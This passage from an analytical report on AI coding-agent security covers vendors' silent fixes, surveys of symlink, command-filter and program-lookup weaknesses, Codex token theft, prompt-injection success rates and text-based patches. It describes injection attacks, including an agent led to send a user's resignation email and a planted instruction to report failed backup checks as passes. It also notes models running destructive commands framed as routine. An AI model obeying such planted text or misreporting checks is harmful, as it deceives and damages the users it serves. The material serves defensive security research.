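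One argument for releasing a fix without notice is that an advisory tells attackers where to look while some people are still running the old version. Without an advisory, attackers who want to learn from a patch, as Meged did, must first find what changed. But Anthropic published the corrected sandbox code four days before the release that it says contained the fix. An attacker watching the repository could have studied the flaw while current versions of Claude Code were still vulnerable. The later silence mainly kept the information from users, who are less likely than attackers to read commits. The argument also weakens as people update, so it supports delaying a notice better than never publishing one.

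Automatic updates are another reason, since a warning may not make people safer if most of them receive the new version without doing anything. But Anthropic lets users switch off automatic updates, and its Homebrew package has a stable channel as well as a latest one. Build servers often stay on a chosen version until someone changes it, and a security notice gives that person a reason to upgrade. Companies also use scanners that compare installed software with the CVE catalogue, and those that rely on CVEs alone cannot flag a flaw that has none.

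A vendor could also argue that too many warnings would make users ignore the important ones. Claude Code sometimes has several releases a week, each with dozens of changes, so a full advisory for every tightened permission check might be excessive. A line in the release notes would be much less of a burden, and Anthropic already labels some entries "Security", including three on 17 April. Guan's demand is also modest, as he told Lyons that issuing a CVE or not can be reasonable, "but the advisory is a must".

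### What users and testers lose

An update protects users only after they install it. An attacker who used the hostname flaw to steal a key in January would still have had it after the fix in March. Guan advises anyone who used the vulnerable setting on a machine with credentials to assume those credentials may have been stolen at any time while the flaw was present, which would mean replacing keys and checking old network records. Users can't follow that advice unless they know which setting was unsafe and for how long. Neither SecurityWeek nor Lyons reports an attack that used the flaw, but users who had never heard of it had no reason to look for one.

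Guan argues that a flawed sandbox is worse than no sandbox, because users without one know they have no protection. He is right about users who gave the agent access to more sensitive material because they trusted the sandbox. They took a risk they had not agreed to, and without a notice they could not reconsider it. His claim is too strong as a general rule, though, because a flawed sandbox still stops attacks that don't use the flaw.

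Releasing a fix without notice also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the fix is complete. If the vendor had disclosed in April that the filter and the operating system could interpret the same hostname differently, testers would have known which assumption had failed. They could have looked for other hostnames that caused the same mismatch and tested other agents for the same problem. Without a notice, they had to find the commit themselves or wait until Guan published in May.

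Nobody outside the vendors can say how common silent fixes are. Guan's case became public because the library was open source, he found the same flaw, and he was willing to argue about it in the press. If a vendor finds and repairs a flaw in a closed component before anyone else notices, outsiders may have no evidence of the fix.

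## Surveys that find one weakness in many coding agents

Anyone who knows of a weakness in one agent can test other agents for it, even if vendors don't announce their fixes. Researchers did this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 and usually found the weakness in most of the agents they tested.

### Links that lead outside the workspace

*GhostApproval*, which the security company Wiz published on 8 July 2026, describes a real case much like the linked folder in the invented example. It covers Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity. Wiz gave each agent a project in which what looked like an ordinary settings file was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. All six agents could be led to write to the sensitive file. The attack worked because the agents treated a file listed in the workspace as if it were stored there.

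The approval step failed too, in several ways. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to undo the change, while Augment changed it without asking at all. Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code asked first, but the prompt named the link and not the file it led to. By Wiz's account, the model in Claude Code had worked out the real target in its reasoning, and the harness left that out of the question it put to the user. (Wiz attributes one identical sentence of reasoning to both Claude Code and Augment, so one of the quotations may be misplaced.)

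Google released a fix 85 days after Wiz's report, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, took 83 days. Cursor's date is less clear. Wiz says Cursor released its fix on 5 June, in version 3.0, but Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* records a test of a later version, 3.2.16, on 30 April. Either the fix reached users weeks before the CVE was published, or one of the public details is wrong.

Anthropic declined the report as "outside our current threat model" because the user had confirmed trust in the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz later found that Claude Code from version 2.1.173 follows the link and warns the user before writing to a sensitive file. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that this warning had shipped in 2.1.32, released nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. The early warning may have missed some cases, or Wiz may have recorded the wrong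 version. Running the same project on 2.1.32, 2.1.42 and 2.1.173 would probably show which explanation is right.

The weakness was already public when Wiz began testing in February 2026. In September 2025, Lee and colleagues reported that seven of the eight agents they tested mishandled links leading outside the workspace. They withheld the agents' names, so outsiders can't tell whether any of Wiz's six vendors had already heard about the problem or tried to fix it.

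### Filters that read a command differently from the shell

Adversa AI's *GuardFall* (30 June 2026) concerns command approval. Adversa AI found a bypass in Hermes, an open-source agent, and then tested ten other popular open-source agents for the same weakness. Many agents judge a command by its text, but the shell changes that text before running the command. It removes quotation marks, fills in variables and replaces an inner command with its output. Claude Code's parsing flaws involved the same problem.

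For each agent, Adversa AI read a recorded version of the code, extracted the part that checks commands and ran test cases directly against it. Of the five groups of cases, three used the kinds of rewriting just described, one used encoded text that a second program decodes and runs, and one used ordinary utilities that become destructive with certain options. Adversa AI then tried attacks on the complete agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and a marker file to show whether a harmful command had run.

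The headline result is that ten of the eleven agents failed, but only five of those ten had a text filter to defeat.

| How the agent guards commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for forbidden patterns in the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | All five groups got past Hermes; opencode missed 16 of 16 cases and Goose 22 of 23 |
| Splits the command into words before matching | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | Cline missed 2 of 13 cases and Roo Code 4 of 18 |
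| Has no text filter and asks the user | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| Runs commands in a disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protects the machine until the user chooses local mode |
| Analyses the command in five steps | Continue | Let none of 21 cases through without asking |

The last two failing groups differ from the others. SWE-agent's container worked as intended, and Adversa AI had to switch it off to harm the machine. The company counts this as a failure because people commonly turn off such protections on build servers and laptops. That is a fair warning about how people use the agents, but they could still turn the protections off even if vendors fixed every text filter in the table. Aider is more worrying because a malicious project can include a configuration file that turns on automatic testing without the user's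 choice.

An attack also works only if the model issues the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when asked directly to run a destructive command, but issued the same command when it appeared to be a routine part of building the project. The tests of the filters don't depend on the model, so they are the stronger evidence. Adversa AI reports no vendor responses, and it did not test closed agents such as Claude Code or Cursor.

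### What Continue did differently

Continue's check first splits a command into words the way the shell would, so added quotation marks no longer hide anything. It asks the user if the command contains a variable that the shell will fill in later, or if output goes into a program that can run it as code. If the command contains an inner command, Continue checks the inner one and never gives the outer command more freedom than the inner one. It blocks a list of destructive commands even if the user's settings allow them.

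The important difference is that Continue asks about several whole kinds of command whose text doesn't show what will run, instead of letting them through. Its rule about variables should therefore stop spellings that nobody has tried yet. Like patch B, this is a structural design, but Continue's developers did not write it in response to GuardFall. It shows what a structural fix could look like, not how well vendors' patches work.

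Passing all 21 cases doesn't prove that Continue's design is complete. Adversa AI names two remaining gaps: an inner command hidden inside a quoted argument, and the many ordinary utilities that certain options make dangerous. Continue passed despite these gaps, so the cases can't represent every route. Adversa AI also chose the cases deliberately, so the zero-failure formula doesn't apply. The company itself says that an agent that fails any of the five groups is unsafe, but one that passes them all is not necessarily safe.

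A second test shows that the check's effectiveness depends on the code around it. Adversa AI sent 24 harmful commands to the complete Continue agent. In the default mode, Continue blocked every command or asked the user about it. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and two altered the marker file. The check still returned "ask the user" for those 18, but the automatic mode ignored that result and enforced only outright blocks, which stopped the other six.

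The design also makes developers answer several unnecessary prompts per session, because many harmless commands contain variables or inner commands. These prompts make the automatic mode attractive. Adversa AI acknowledges this problem and does not claim to have solved it.

### Programs looked up in the project folder

An agent often starts other programs, such as the version-control program Git. If the agent gives Windows only a program's name and not its location, Windows may look in the current folder before the system folders. A malicious project can then supply its own program under the expected name, and this works because the agent treats the first match as the right program.

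Mindgard found this weakness in Cursor on 15 December 2025. On Windows, Cursor ran the fake copy of Git in a project folder as soon as someone opened the folder, and kept running it while the folder stayed open. The attack needed neither prompt injection nor a model. Mindgard reported it the same day, but an automated invitation to Cursor's bounty programme failed. When Mindgard submitted the report through HackerOne in January, the reviewers closed it as out of scope, then reproduced the flaw and reopened it. Mindgard got no reply to its requests for updates in February, March and April, and published the details on 14 July 2026.

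In *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, Cymulate's Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) had already reported the same kind of weakness in GitHub Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI, the Codex desktop app and Cursor's command-line version. In Copilot CLI, the project's program ran before the folder-trust dialog appeared. In Cursor's command-line version, the agent's file-writing tool could create the malicious program without asking, so an attacker didn't need to put it in the project beforehand. This kind of weakness dates back to at least 2020, when Git Credential Manager Core had a flaw that made it run a false copy of Git in much the same way (The Hacker News, 2026).

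Outsiders can learn little about a repair from a passed test, as the eventual fix in Cursor shows. On 15 July, Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* called the issue out of scope and recommended Workspace Trust, a restricted mode for unfamiliar folders. It named no fixed version. The Hacker News found no mention of the flaw in Cursor's 33 published advisories. The flaw now has a CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093*, which cites Mindgard and VulnCheck, a company that catalogues vulnerabilities, but no advisory from Cursor.

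Meanwhile, a customer whose security team had paused its use of Cursor read press reports that Cursor had addressed the flaw on 13 July. In a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, the customer wrote that a recent build no longer ran the false program, even with Workspace Trust off. The customer couldn't tell from this test whether Cursor had changed how it looks for Git. Cursor confirmed in August that it had. The editor now finds Git itself, runs it by its full path and rejects any copy in the project folder or the folders above it. Cursor tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

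This is a structural fix, because the contents of the project folder no longer matter when the editor looks for Git. But Cursor's statement covers only Git in the editor. Kalendarov and colleagues had reported a problem with a different program in the command-line version, and Cursor had closed that report in February. The fix may well be complete if the vulnerability class is defined narrowly, as the editor running a false copy of Git. A broader definition would include any Cursor product that runs a program from an untrusted folder, which makes the command-line version an obvious place to test.

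### Old editor features and shared folders

Ari Marzouk's research, which he named IDEsaster, is broader than the other surveys. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that he had found more than 30 flaws in six months, 24 of which had CVEs, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Roo Code and Cline. He was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE [code editor] tested". The products shared the assumption behind Cursor's configuration flaws.

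Cymulate found a later example in Kiro, AWS's editor. The agent could write a file that makes the editor run a task the next time someone opens the folder. AWS fixed this in Kiro 0.11, which asks the user before the agent changes such files, and revised its documentation. The fix applies whatever caused the model to write the file, but it depends on AWS having identified every file that can start a program.

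In another Cymulate survey, *CVE-2026-35603*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) report that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all trusted configuration in a folder that any user of a Windows machine can write to. One user could therefore have commands run in another user's session. The researchers describe Anthropic as the most responsible of the vendors in this case, but Anthropic had declined Wiz's report four months earlier, so one survey is a poor basis for ranking vendors.

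### How the vendors responded

The table compares vendors' responses for the products that the surveys name. It omits GuardFall because Adversa AI doesn't report any vendor responses, and the Takedown paper by Lee and colleagues because it doesn't name the vendors. "Mitigated" means that the vendor reduced the risk without accepting the report as a vulnerability. Where the last column gives a month, the status may have changed since then.

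| Weakness | Product | Response to the report | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links outside the workspace | Amazon Q Developer | Accepted | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| | Cursor | Accepted | Fixed in 3.0 |
| | Google Antigravity | Accepted | Fixed in 1.19.6 |
| | Claude Code | Declined as outside the threat model | Mitigated by a warning |
| | Augment | Acknowledged | Unanswered since, as of July 2026 |
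| | Windsurf | Acknowledged | Unanswered since, as of July 2026 |
| Unsafe program lookup | Cursor editor | Declined as out of scope | Fixed for Git; Cursor advises 3.13.25 or later |
| | Cursor command line | Declined | No fix as of June 2026 |
| | GitHub Copilot CLI | Accepted as low severity | No fix as of June 2026 |
| | Gemini CLI | Accepted as valid | No fix as of June 2026 |
| | Codex desktop app | Declined as not applicable | No fix as of June 2026 |
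| | Kiro CLI | Accepted | Fixed in 2.10.0 |
| Agent changes editor configuration | Kiro editor | Accepted | Fixed in 0.11 and documented |
| | Claude Code | Documented in a security warning | No code change announced |

The Kiro CLI entry comes from Exploit Intel's *Executable Resolution from Untrusted Project Directory in Kiro CLI on Windows*, a copy of the CVE record. In it, AWS accepted a type of flaw that OpenAI and Cursor had turned down, in which a program runs because it is in the project folder.

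A report's status can mislead outsiders about whether the vendor has changed the behaviour. GitHub paid a bounty for the Copilot report and closed it as "resolved", but said it might not change the behaviour immediately. Anthropic and Cursor both declined reports about behaviour that they changed anyway. Anthropic says it made its change before the report arrived, and Cursor made its change months afterwards. A refusal shows what the vendor is willing to promise, and an outsider still has to test the current version to find out what it does.

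### When the vendor says it is not a flaw

A vendor that declines a report, as Anthropic did in Meged's second round, may never have accepted the invariant that the researcher tested. It can then truthfully say that it has fixed every flaw it recognises, while the researcher still counts open ones. Retesting won't settle this, because they disagree about what the product should guarantee.

The vendors have a reasonable case for limiting what counts as a flaw, since otherwise they would have to include every harmful action that a user had approved. Cursor says its customers choose which repositories, prompts and tools to bring in, and that it gives them controls for managing the risk. OpenAI told Cymulate that an attacker who can replace Git remotely already has access to the system. Opening a stranger's project has always carried some risk, because building or testing it runs the stranger's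 code even without an agent. Lee and colleagues accept part of this argument, calling an attacker who controls the whole workspace "a relatively strong adversary".

The researchers reply that these arguments describe a different situation from the one they reported. Cymulate's attacker put another copy of Git in a project that the developer would download, rather than replacing the copy installed on the developer's computer. Wiz argues that approval means little when the prompt leaves out the file that will change. It also notes that "the majority of vendors" treated the link problem as a vulnerability, though its own table shows that only three of the six had fixed it.

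Anthropic's argument is stronger for folder trust than for the edit. Someone who trusts a project has a reason to let the agent change files in it, but has not agreed to changes elsewhere. Approving a prompt that names the wrong file doesn't amount to agreeing to those changes. Anthropic seems to have seen some value in giving users the missing information, since it added the warning as what it called "proactive security hardening".

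Folder trust also protects users for less time than the vendors' arguments suggest. In Copilot CLI, the malicious program ran before the user had a chance to refuse. Kiro asked about trust only once, and the user's answer still applied after a prompt injection had led the agent to rewrite the project's configuration, which the user had not seen in its new form when answering. Cursor's control was off by default, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Will Keep Default That Lets Repos Run Code on Open*, an undated news summary.

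The same question applies to the design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that many products use to give agents extra tools. An agent can run an MCP tool locally by starting a program named in a configuration file. One agent that Lee and colleagues studied kept this file in the workspace and let the model rewrite it, so an attacker could choose the program. Adversa AI cites another finding, TrustFall, in which Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI started such programs outside any sandbox once the user had trusted a folder.

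Whether local launch is itself a vulnerability depends on what the design is supposed to guarantee. One can reasonably defend it by saying that its whole purpose is to start the configured program, and that each product must control who edits the configuration. If so, an agent that protects its configuration file has a complete fix. The opposing argument is that when many products copy a standard, they should not each have to add the same protection separately. In that case, protecting the file blocks one way to exploit the weakness, but the class of vulnerability remains until the standard limits what a configuration can start.

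Cymulate also reported an attack on Codex CLI in which a web search led to commands running outside the sandbox. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Windows Binary Hijacking Attack Surface in Codex CLI* (2026), OpenAI closed that report as "Not Reproducible". This dispute is about facts rather than responsibility, and an independent test on the same version and settings could resolve it.

### Reports that the counts leave out

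Disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability also affects the surveys' totals. Lee and colleagues describe 15 security issues in the eight agents they studied. By combining weaknesses, they could run arbitrary commands in five agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine in four, without the user approving anything. In their list of outcomes, two issues have CVEs, three are duplicates (the paper's text says two) and ten are listed only as "reported". The list leaves out anything the vendors called intended behaviour, often on the grounds that the user had started the attack by, for example, searching the web.

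Three of the agents in the paper could mistake two commands for one because they did not check for line breaks. One agent's flaw received a CVE, while another's is listed only as reported by the researchers. The third agent is not listed for this flaw, perhaps because its vendor considered the behaviour intended. The link problem, which affected nearly every agent, has no entry of its own either. A reader who used the list as a record of what needed fixing would miss the third agent's flaw and the link problem.

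Because the paper also omits the agents' version numbers, outsiders can't match most of the ten unresolved reports to later releases. Wiz's survey is much more useful here because it names the products and the fixed versions, but it describes no follow-up tests of those versions. The fixed agents may handle a linked file correctly and still mishandle a linked folder, or a file that someone replaces with a link after the user approves the edit. Wiz found the same weakness in six products but did not look for every route to it in any of them.

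A survey is still useful for testing a particular fix, because it gives outsiders routes to try that the original report did not include. Adversa AI published its test cases for developers to run on every release, and hopes that passing GuardFall will become a recognised baseline. Running these tests would catch a filter that stopped working and let outsiders compare agents on the same cases, although a narrow patch can pass any fixed list of cases.

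## Fixes made in the model or on the vendor's servers

A tester who runs an agent on their own machine can keep the old version and run the same cases on both versions, as Garware did with PraisonAI. When the vendor changes the model or its servers, outsiders have no file to compare and can't run the old service once the vendor has replaced it. If they didn't record how it behaved beforehand, they may not be able to show that anything changed.

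The agent's behaviour can also change without a new version number. A vendor can alter its servers at any time, release the change to some customers before others, and withdraw it if it causes problems. Two people who run the same test on the same day may therefore get different results, and a pass in March is weak evidence that the test would still pass in May.

Outsiders can also tell little about why a server refused an input. The vendor may have corrected the faulty code, or put a filter in front of it that recognises the researcher's input. Testers can try variants of that input, but the vendor can see every attempt in its logs and could block each variant as it arrives.

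### The branch name in Codex's cloud service

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs each task in a container, an isolated environment on a server. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), the container copies the user's repository from GitHub and logs in with a short-lived access token. Researchers at Phantom Labs, part of the security company BeyondTrust, found that an attacker could steal this token with a malicious branch name. (A branch is a separate line of work within a repository.)

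Codex had treated the name as a label, but its setup script passed the name to the shell, so an attacker didn't have to fool a model. Anthropic's security-review workflow had a similar flaw with pull request titles, which it passed to the model rather than the shell.

BeyondTrust published its report on 30 March 2026. Clawdbytes, a summary site and so a weak source, says OpenAI rated the flaw "Critical P1" and had fixed it by 5 February, 53 days earlier. TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* lists stronger input validation, shell escaping and token controls as the three parts of the fix. Validation rejects names that look dangerous. Escaping is the structural part because it makes the shell treat a name as plain text whatever it contains. Token controls limit what a thief could do with a stolen token, which would help even if other text still reached the shell.

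TechRadar also told readers to "update now", but users can't install a change to OpenAI's containers. They can only test the service as it currently runs.

| Part of the fix | What a researcher could retest | What rests on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| The reported trigger | Whether it still works in the researcher's own repository | When the fix reached every server |
| Input validation | Which branch names the service accepts | The rule itself, and which other inputs it covers |
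| Shell escaping | Whether odd but permitted names work normally | Whether every script escapes every value it receives |
| Token controls | What a token from the researcher's own task can do, if the task exposes it | How the service handles tokens before a task starts |

The first two parts of the fix also make each other harder to test. A researcher could create a harmless branch whose name contains unusual characters that Git permits. If Codex works on the branch normally, OpenAI is probably escaping the name. If Codex rejects the name, the researcher learns only about the validation. Strict validation is good for users, but it stops the name before it reaches the escaping.

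The reported fix may well be complete for branch names. A broader requirement would be that no text from outside OpenAI runs as a command while the container starts. OpenAI's engineers could check this by listing every value that reaches the setup scripts, but outsiders can only vary the values they control and watch what happens.

### When a fix changes a rate

OpenAI's escaping works the same way every time. A vendor can also respond to an attack by retraining the model, adding a classifier to detect attacks, or giving the model another instruction. These fixes change how often the attack succeeds but may not stop it altogether.

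OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a fix of this kind to the company's browser agent, a different product from Codex. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent. The model proposes a hidden instruction, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, receives the copy's response and private reasoning, and revises the instruction several times before settling on an attack. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

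OpenAI then trained the browser agent to resist the attacks that had worked, strengthened the safeguards around it, and gave the new model to all Atlas users. OpenAI's attacker found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had shown, partly because it had access to reasoning that OpenAI doesn't disclose. That access is a good reason to do such testing internally. But OpenAI gives no success rates for attacks on the old and new models, and outsiders can't measure the improvement without access to the old model.

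Even a published rate needs some arithmetic. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% after 69 attempts. If the vendor cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693 attempts for the same chance. Each tenfold cut in the success rate therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.

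How much this helps depends on how easily an attacker can keep trying without being noticed. An attacker who has to keep sending messages to one company may attract attention, especially if the company watches for failed actions by its agent. But someone who plants text in a popular public repository may get hundreds of attempts with no extra effort, since every agent that reads the text is another chance.

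The formula can also mislead because a published rate is usually an average over many situations. Suppose an attack always works in one of a test's 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula implies that after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attack will have succeeded in about 63 of them. It will actually have succeeded in only one, but an attacker who can choose the situation will choose that one. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may do better than the first.

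### The published attack rates

Anthropic announced its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Published rates for coding go out of date about as fast as new models are released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers tests done before the model's September release, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic tested the model's behaviour as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

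Digital Applied (2026), an agency blog, cites an actual coding rate from the June system card for Fable 5. The table lists the card's figures beside academic results that *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) collected from other teams. Those results concern skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a particular task. An attacker can hide their own instructions in a skill.

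| Model and task | Attacker | Size of the test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adapts the attack | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Adapts the attack | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, skills | Researchers' handmade injections | 202 pairs of injection and task | 7–17% |
| Google's Gemini models, skills | Researchers' handmade injections | 202 pairs of injection and task | 57–83% |
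| Claude Sonnet 4.6, skills | Program that refines the attack after each run | 100 skills, four kinds of injection | 34–57% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, skills | Program that hides a single instruction | 25 tasks from one benchmark | 89% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2, skills | Program that hides a single instruction | 27 tasks from another benchmark | 16% |

The two Codex rows come from the same method and model, but one rate is more than five times the other because the tasks differed. Mecca and colleagues warn against comparing results across studies, and the table can't be used to rank vendors. Several of the models are also old.

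Digital Applied's 0.41% could be the chance that a single attempt succeeds or the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded. Under the first reading, 200 independent attempts on Fable 5 would succeed at least once 56% of the time, compared with about 99% for Opus 4.8. Under the second, Fable 5 is far more robust, since 200 attempts would produce a success in only 0.41% of scenarios. Anthropic is more reserved in the card's own summary, where it calls the models' resistance to malicious attacks on agents "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

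Safeguards outside the model can matter as much as the model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online digest of the Mythos Preview system card, reports attack success rates for browsing, which is a different task from coding. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.41% of the time without safeguards and 7.43% with them. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in one of 148 cases (0.68%) without safeguards and in none with them. By the zero-failure bound, no successes in 148 random trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

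Outsiders can't reproduce the system-card figures exactly, since they would need Anthropic's scenarios, its attacker and its choice of safeguards. They could run their own attacks, but low success rates take many trials to measure. If attacks on a model succeeded 2.09% of the time, 100 attempts would still all fail about 12% of the time. By the standard formula, a tester would need roughly 700 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.09% to 0.41%.

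The handmade injections are easier to reuse because they come from a public benchmark, Skill-Inject. Mecca and colleagues ran 165 of its cases through their own system. An outsider could repeat that kind of test on a newer model, and on the old one while the vendor still offers it. But a vendor can train its next model on the benchmark, and a better score may then be partly due to training on those cases.

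A fix in a model also reaches only the people who use that model. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work. A company whose build server still calls an older Haiku doesn't get that improvement, even if it installs every update to the harness.

### Patches written as instructions

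Mecca and colleagues also tested patches that are themselves text for the model to follow. Their system looks for weaknesses in skills and proposes changes to fix them. They chose five popular public skills in which it had found a weakness, and ran each with six models in OpenCode, an open-source agent. The attacks were in material the skill was meant to read, such as tickets and web pages. They counted an attack as successful only if it had an effect in the test container that they could verify independently.

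| Skill | Assumption that failed | Successful attacks before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the user can reach the logged-in browser session | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| B | Text from a web page is safe to run in the shell | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C | Code in a contributor's pull request is safe to run | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| D | A request contains only plain text | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
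| E | A login credential may go to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The patches reduced the successful runs from 13 of 30 to three. For skill A, the patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the script immediately without showing the warning. Mecca and colleagues call this patch correct and blame the model. It is fair to call the patch's text correct, but the model couldn't have skipped the consent step if the harness had enforced it.

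The other two failures have a different explanation. The patch for skill E forbade the agent to forward the credential, but this warning was in the troubleshooting section. Two DeepSeek models went straight to the publishing step, and the warning does not appear in their records. An author could move the warning, but the fix would still depend on the model obeying it.

All six models described the attacks on skills B and C as suspicious or unsafe in at least some form, but some carried them out anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all five attacks even before the patches. The same patched skill can therefore be safe with one model and unsafe with another, and a user who switches to a cheaper model may reopen a flaw.

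The fall from 13 to three is large enough to suggest that the patches helped, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate for any of them. Each combination of model and skill had only one run before the patch and one after. If an attack still worked 20% of the time on a patched skill, a single run would look clean four times out of five. Skill D was never exploited, even before its patch, so its six clean runs aren't evidence that the patch works. A determined attacker would also rewrite the attacks to get around the patches, and Mecca and colleagues don't report trying this.

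Outsiders can't yet repeat this part of the work. The researchers have published their system and most of their data, but are withholding the live attacks and the names of the skills while the skills' authors deal with the flaws.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that any fix to the model will be complete. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C makes the argument by comparing prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent every such attack by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

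A language model has no such separation, since it reads instructions and untrusted text as one sequence. Developers can mark the untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for attacks, but these methods all try to add a distinction that the model doesn't make on its own. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never be able to fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection. He advises customers to beware of any product whose maker claims to stop prompt injection.

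OpenAI took a similar view two weeks later, in its December 2025 post about Atlas. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This is more persuasive than most vendor statements because it goes against the company's commercial interest. But neither statement is a proof. David C's argument is about how current models work, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart. The falling attack rates don't refute him, since he expects developers to make attacks less likely.

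The best reply to this pessimism is that the harness can limit the damage, and David C largely agrees. He wants safeguards that restrict what the system can do without depending on a language model. He also quotes a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's bug report could then use only tokens that the stranger could use.

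OpenAI came close to this rule when it separated the two stages of its Codex workflow. Even if an attacker fools the model in the stage that reads untrusted text, the model can't reveal a token it never receives. A vendor can therefore have a complete fix for a particular invariant even though prompt injection remains unsolved, so "prompt injection is unsolvable" is a poor excuse for a vulnerability in the harness.

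Limits of this kind make agents less useful, because many useful jobs need both untrusted text and real privileges. An agent that publishes fixes for bugs reported by strangers, for example, must read their reports and have permission to publish. The harness can require a person's approval before the agent publishes, but people approve things carelessly, and the approval prompt may omit important details. David C says that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

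Some attacks also stay within every limit a harness sets. One injection that Mecca and colleagues generated for their tests was in a skill for checking whether backups can be restored. It told the agent to report failed checks as passes, supposedly to avoid unnecessary alarms, which would leave the company unaware of a bad backup until it needed it. The agent could obey without using any forbidden command, file or network connection, so even a harness that enforced all its limits perfectly would not stop the attack.

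## How often security fixes prove incomplete

Many of the failed fixes described so far became public because they failed, so they can't show how often fixes fail in general. Measuring that requires a large set of fixes collected without regard to whether they worked. Researchers have built such sets for open-source software, where anyone can read the later changes to the code, but not for coding agents.

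### Counts from open-source software

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined fixes recorded up to the end of 2016. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) examined a larger set that runs to May 2025. Both studies started from the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered only the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

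| Study | Sample | What counts as incomplete | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects | Developers had to finish the repair in a later change, more than a day after the first | About 7% |
| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 CVEs | The NVD lists a further patch that finished the repair | 2.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 26 known failures in the Linux kernel | The fix missed part of the flaw, repaired it wrongly or caused a new one | None |

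Li and Paxson searched each project's history for later changes whose descriptions mentioned the CVE or the earlier fix. They found more than one change for 22% of the CVEs. If developers had made all the changes within 24 hours, Li and Paxson treated them as one fix delivered in pieces. That left 440 CVEs, and they read a random sample of 50. In 26 of those, the first fix had left part of the vulnerability open. Applied to the whole set, this gives

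(26/50) × (440/3,094) ≈ 7.4%.

The same calculation gives about 5% for fixes that introduced a new error. With only 50 cases behind the 7% estimate, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 5.5% to 9.3%. Half of the incomplete fixes in the sample took more than six months to complete.

Qi and colleagues found a much lower rate, with incomplete fixes for 2.6% of the CVEs in their set. The NVD listed several patches for 1,646 of the CVEs, and three researchers sorted these by hand, classing 641 as incomplete fixes. The two studies counted different things, so comparing their rates can't show whether developers have got better at fixing flaws since 2016.

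The gap is even wider when both studies are counted by the same rule. Qi and colleagues give the timing for 518 of the incomplete fixes, and developers completed 336 of those within a day. Li and Paxson would have left those 336 out. The remaining 182 are 0.7% of all the CVEs, or 1.2% if the 123 incomplete fixes without timing are included, compared with Li and Paxson's 7%.

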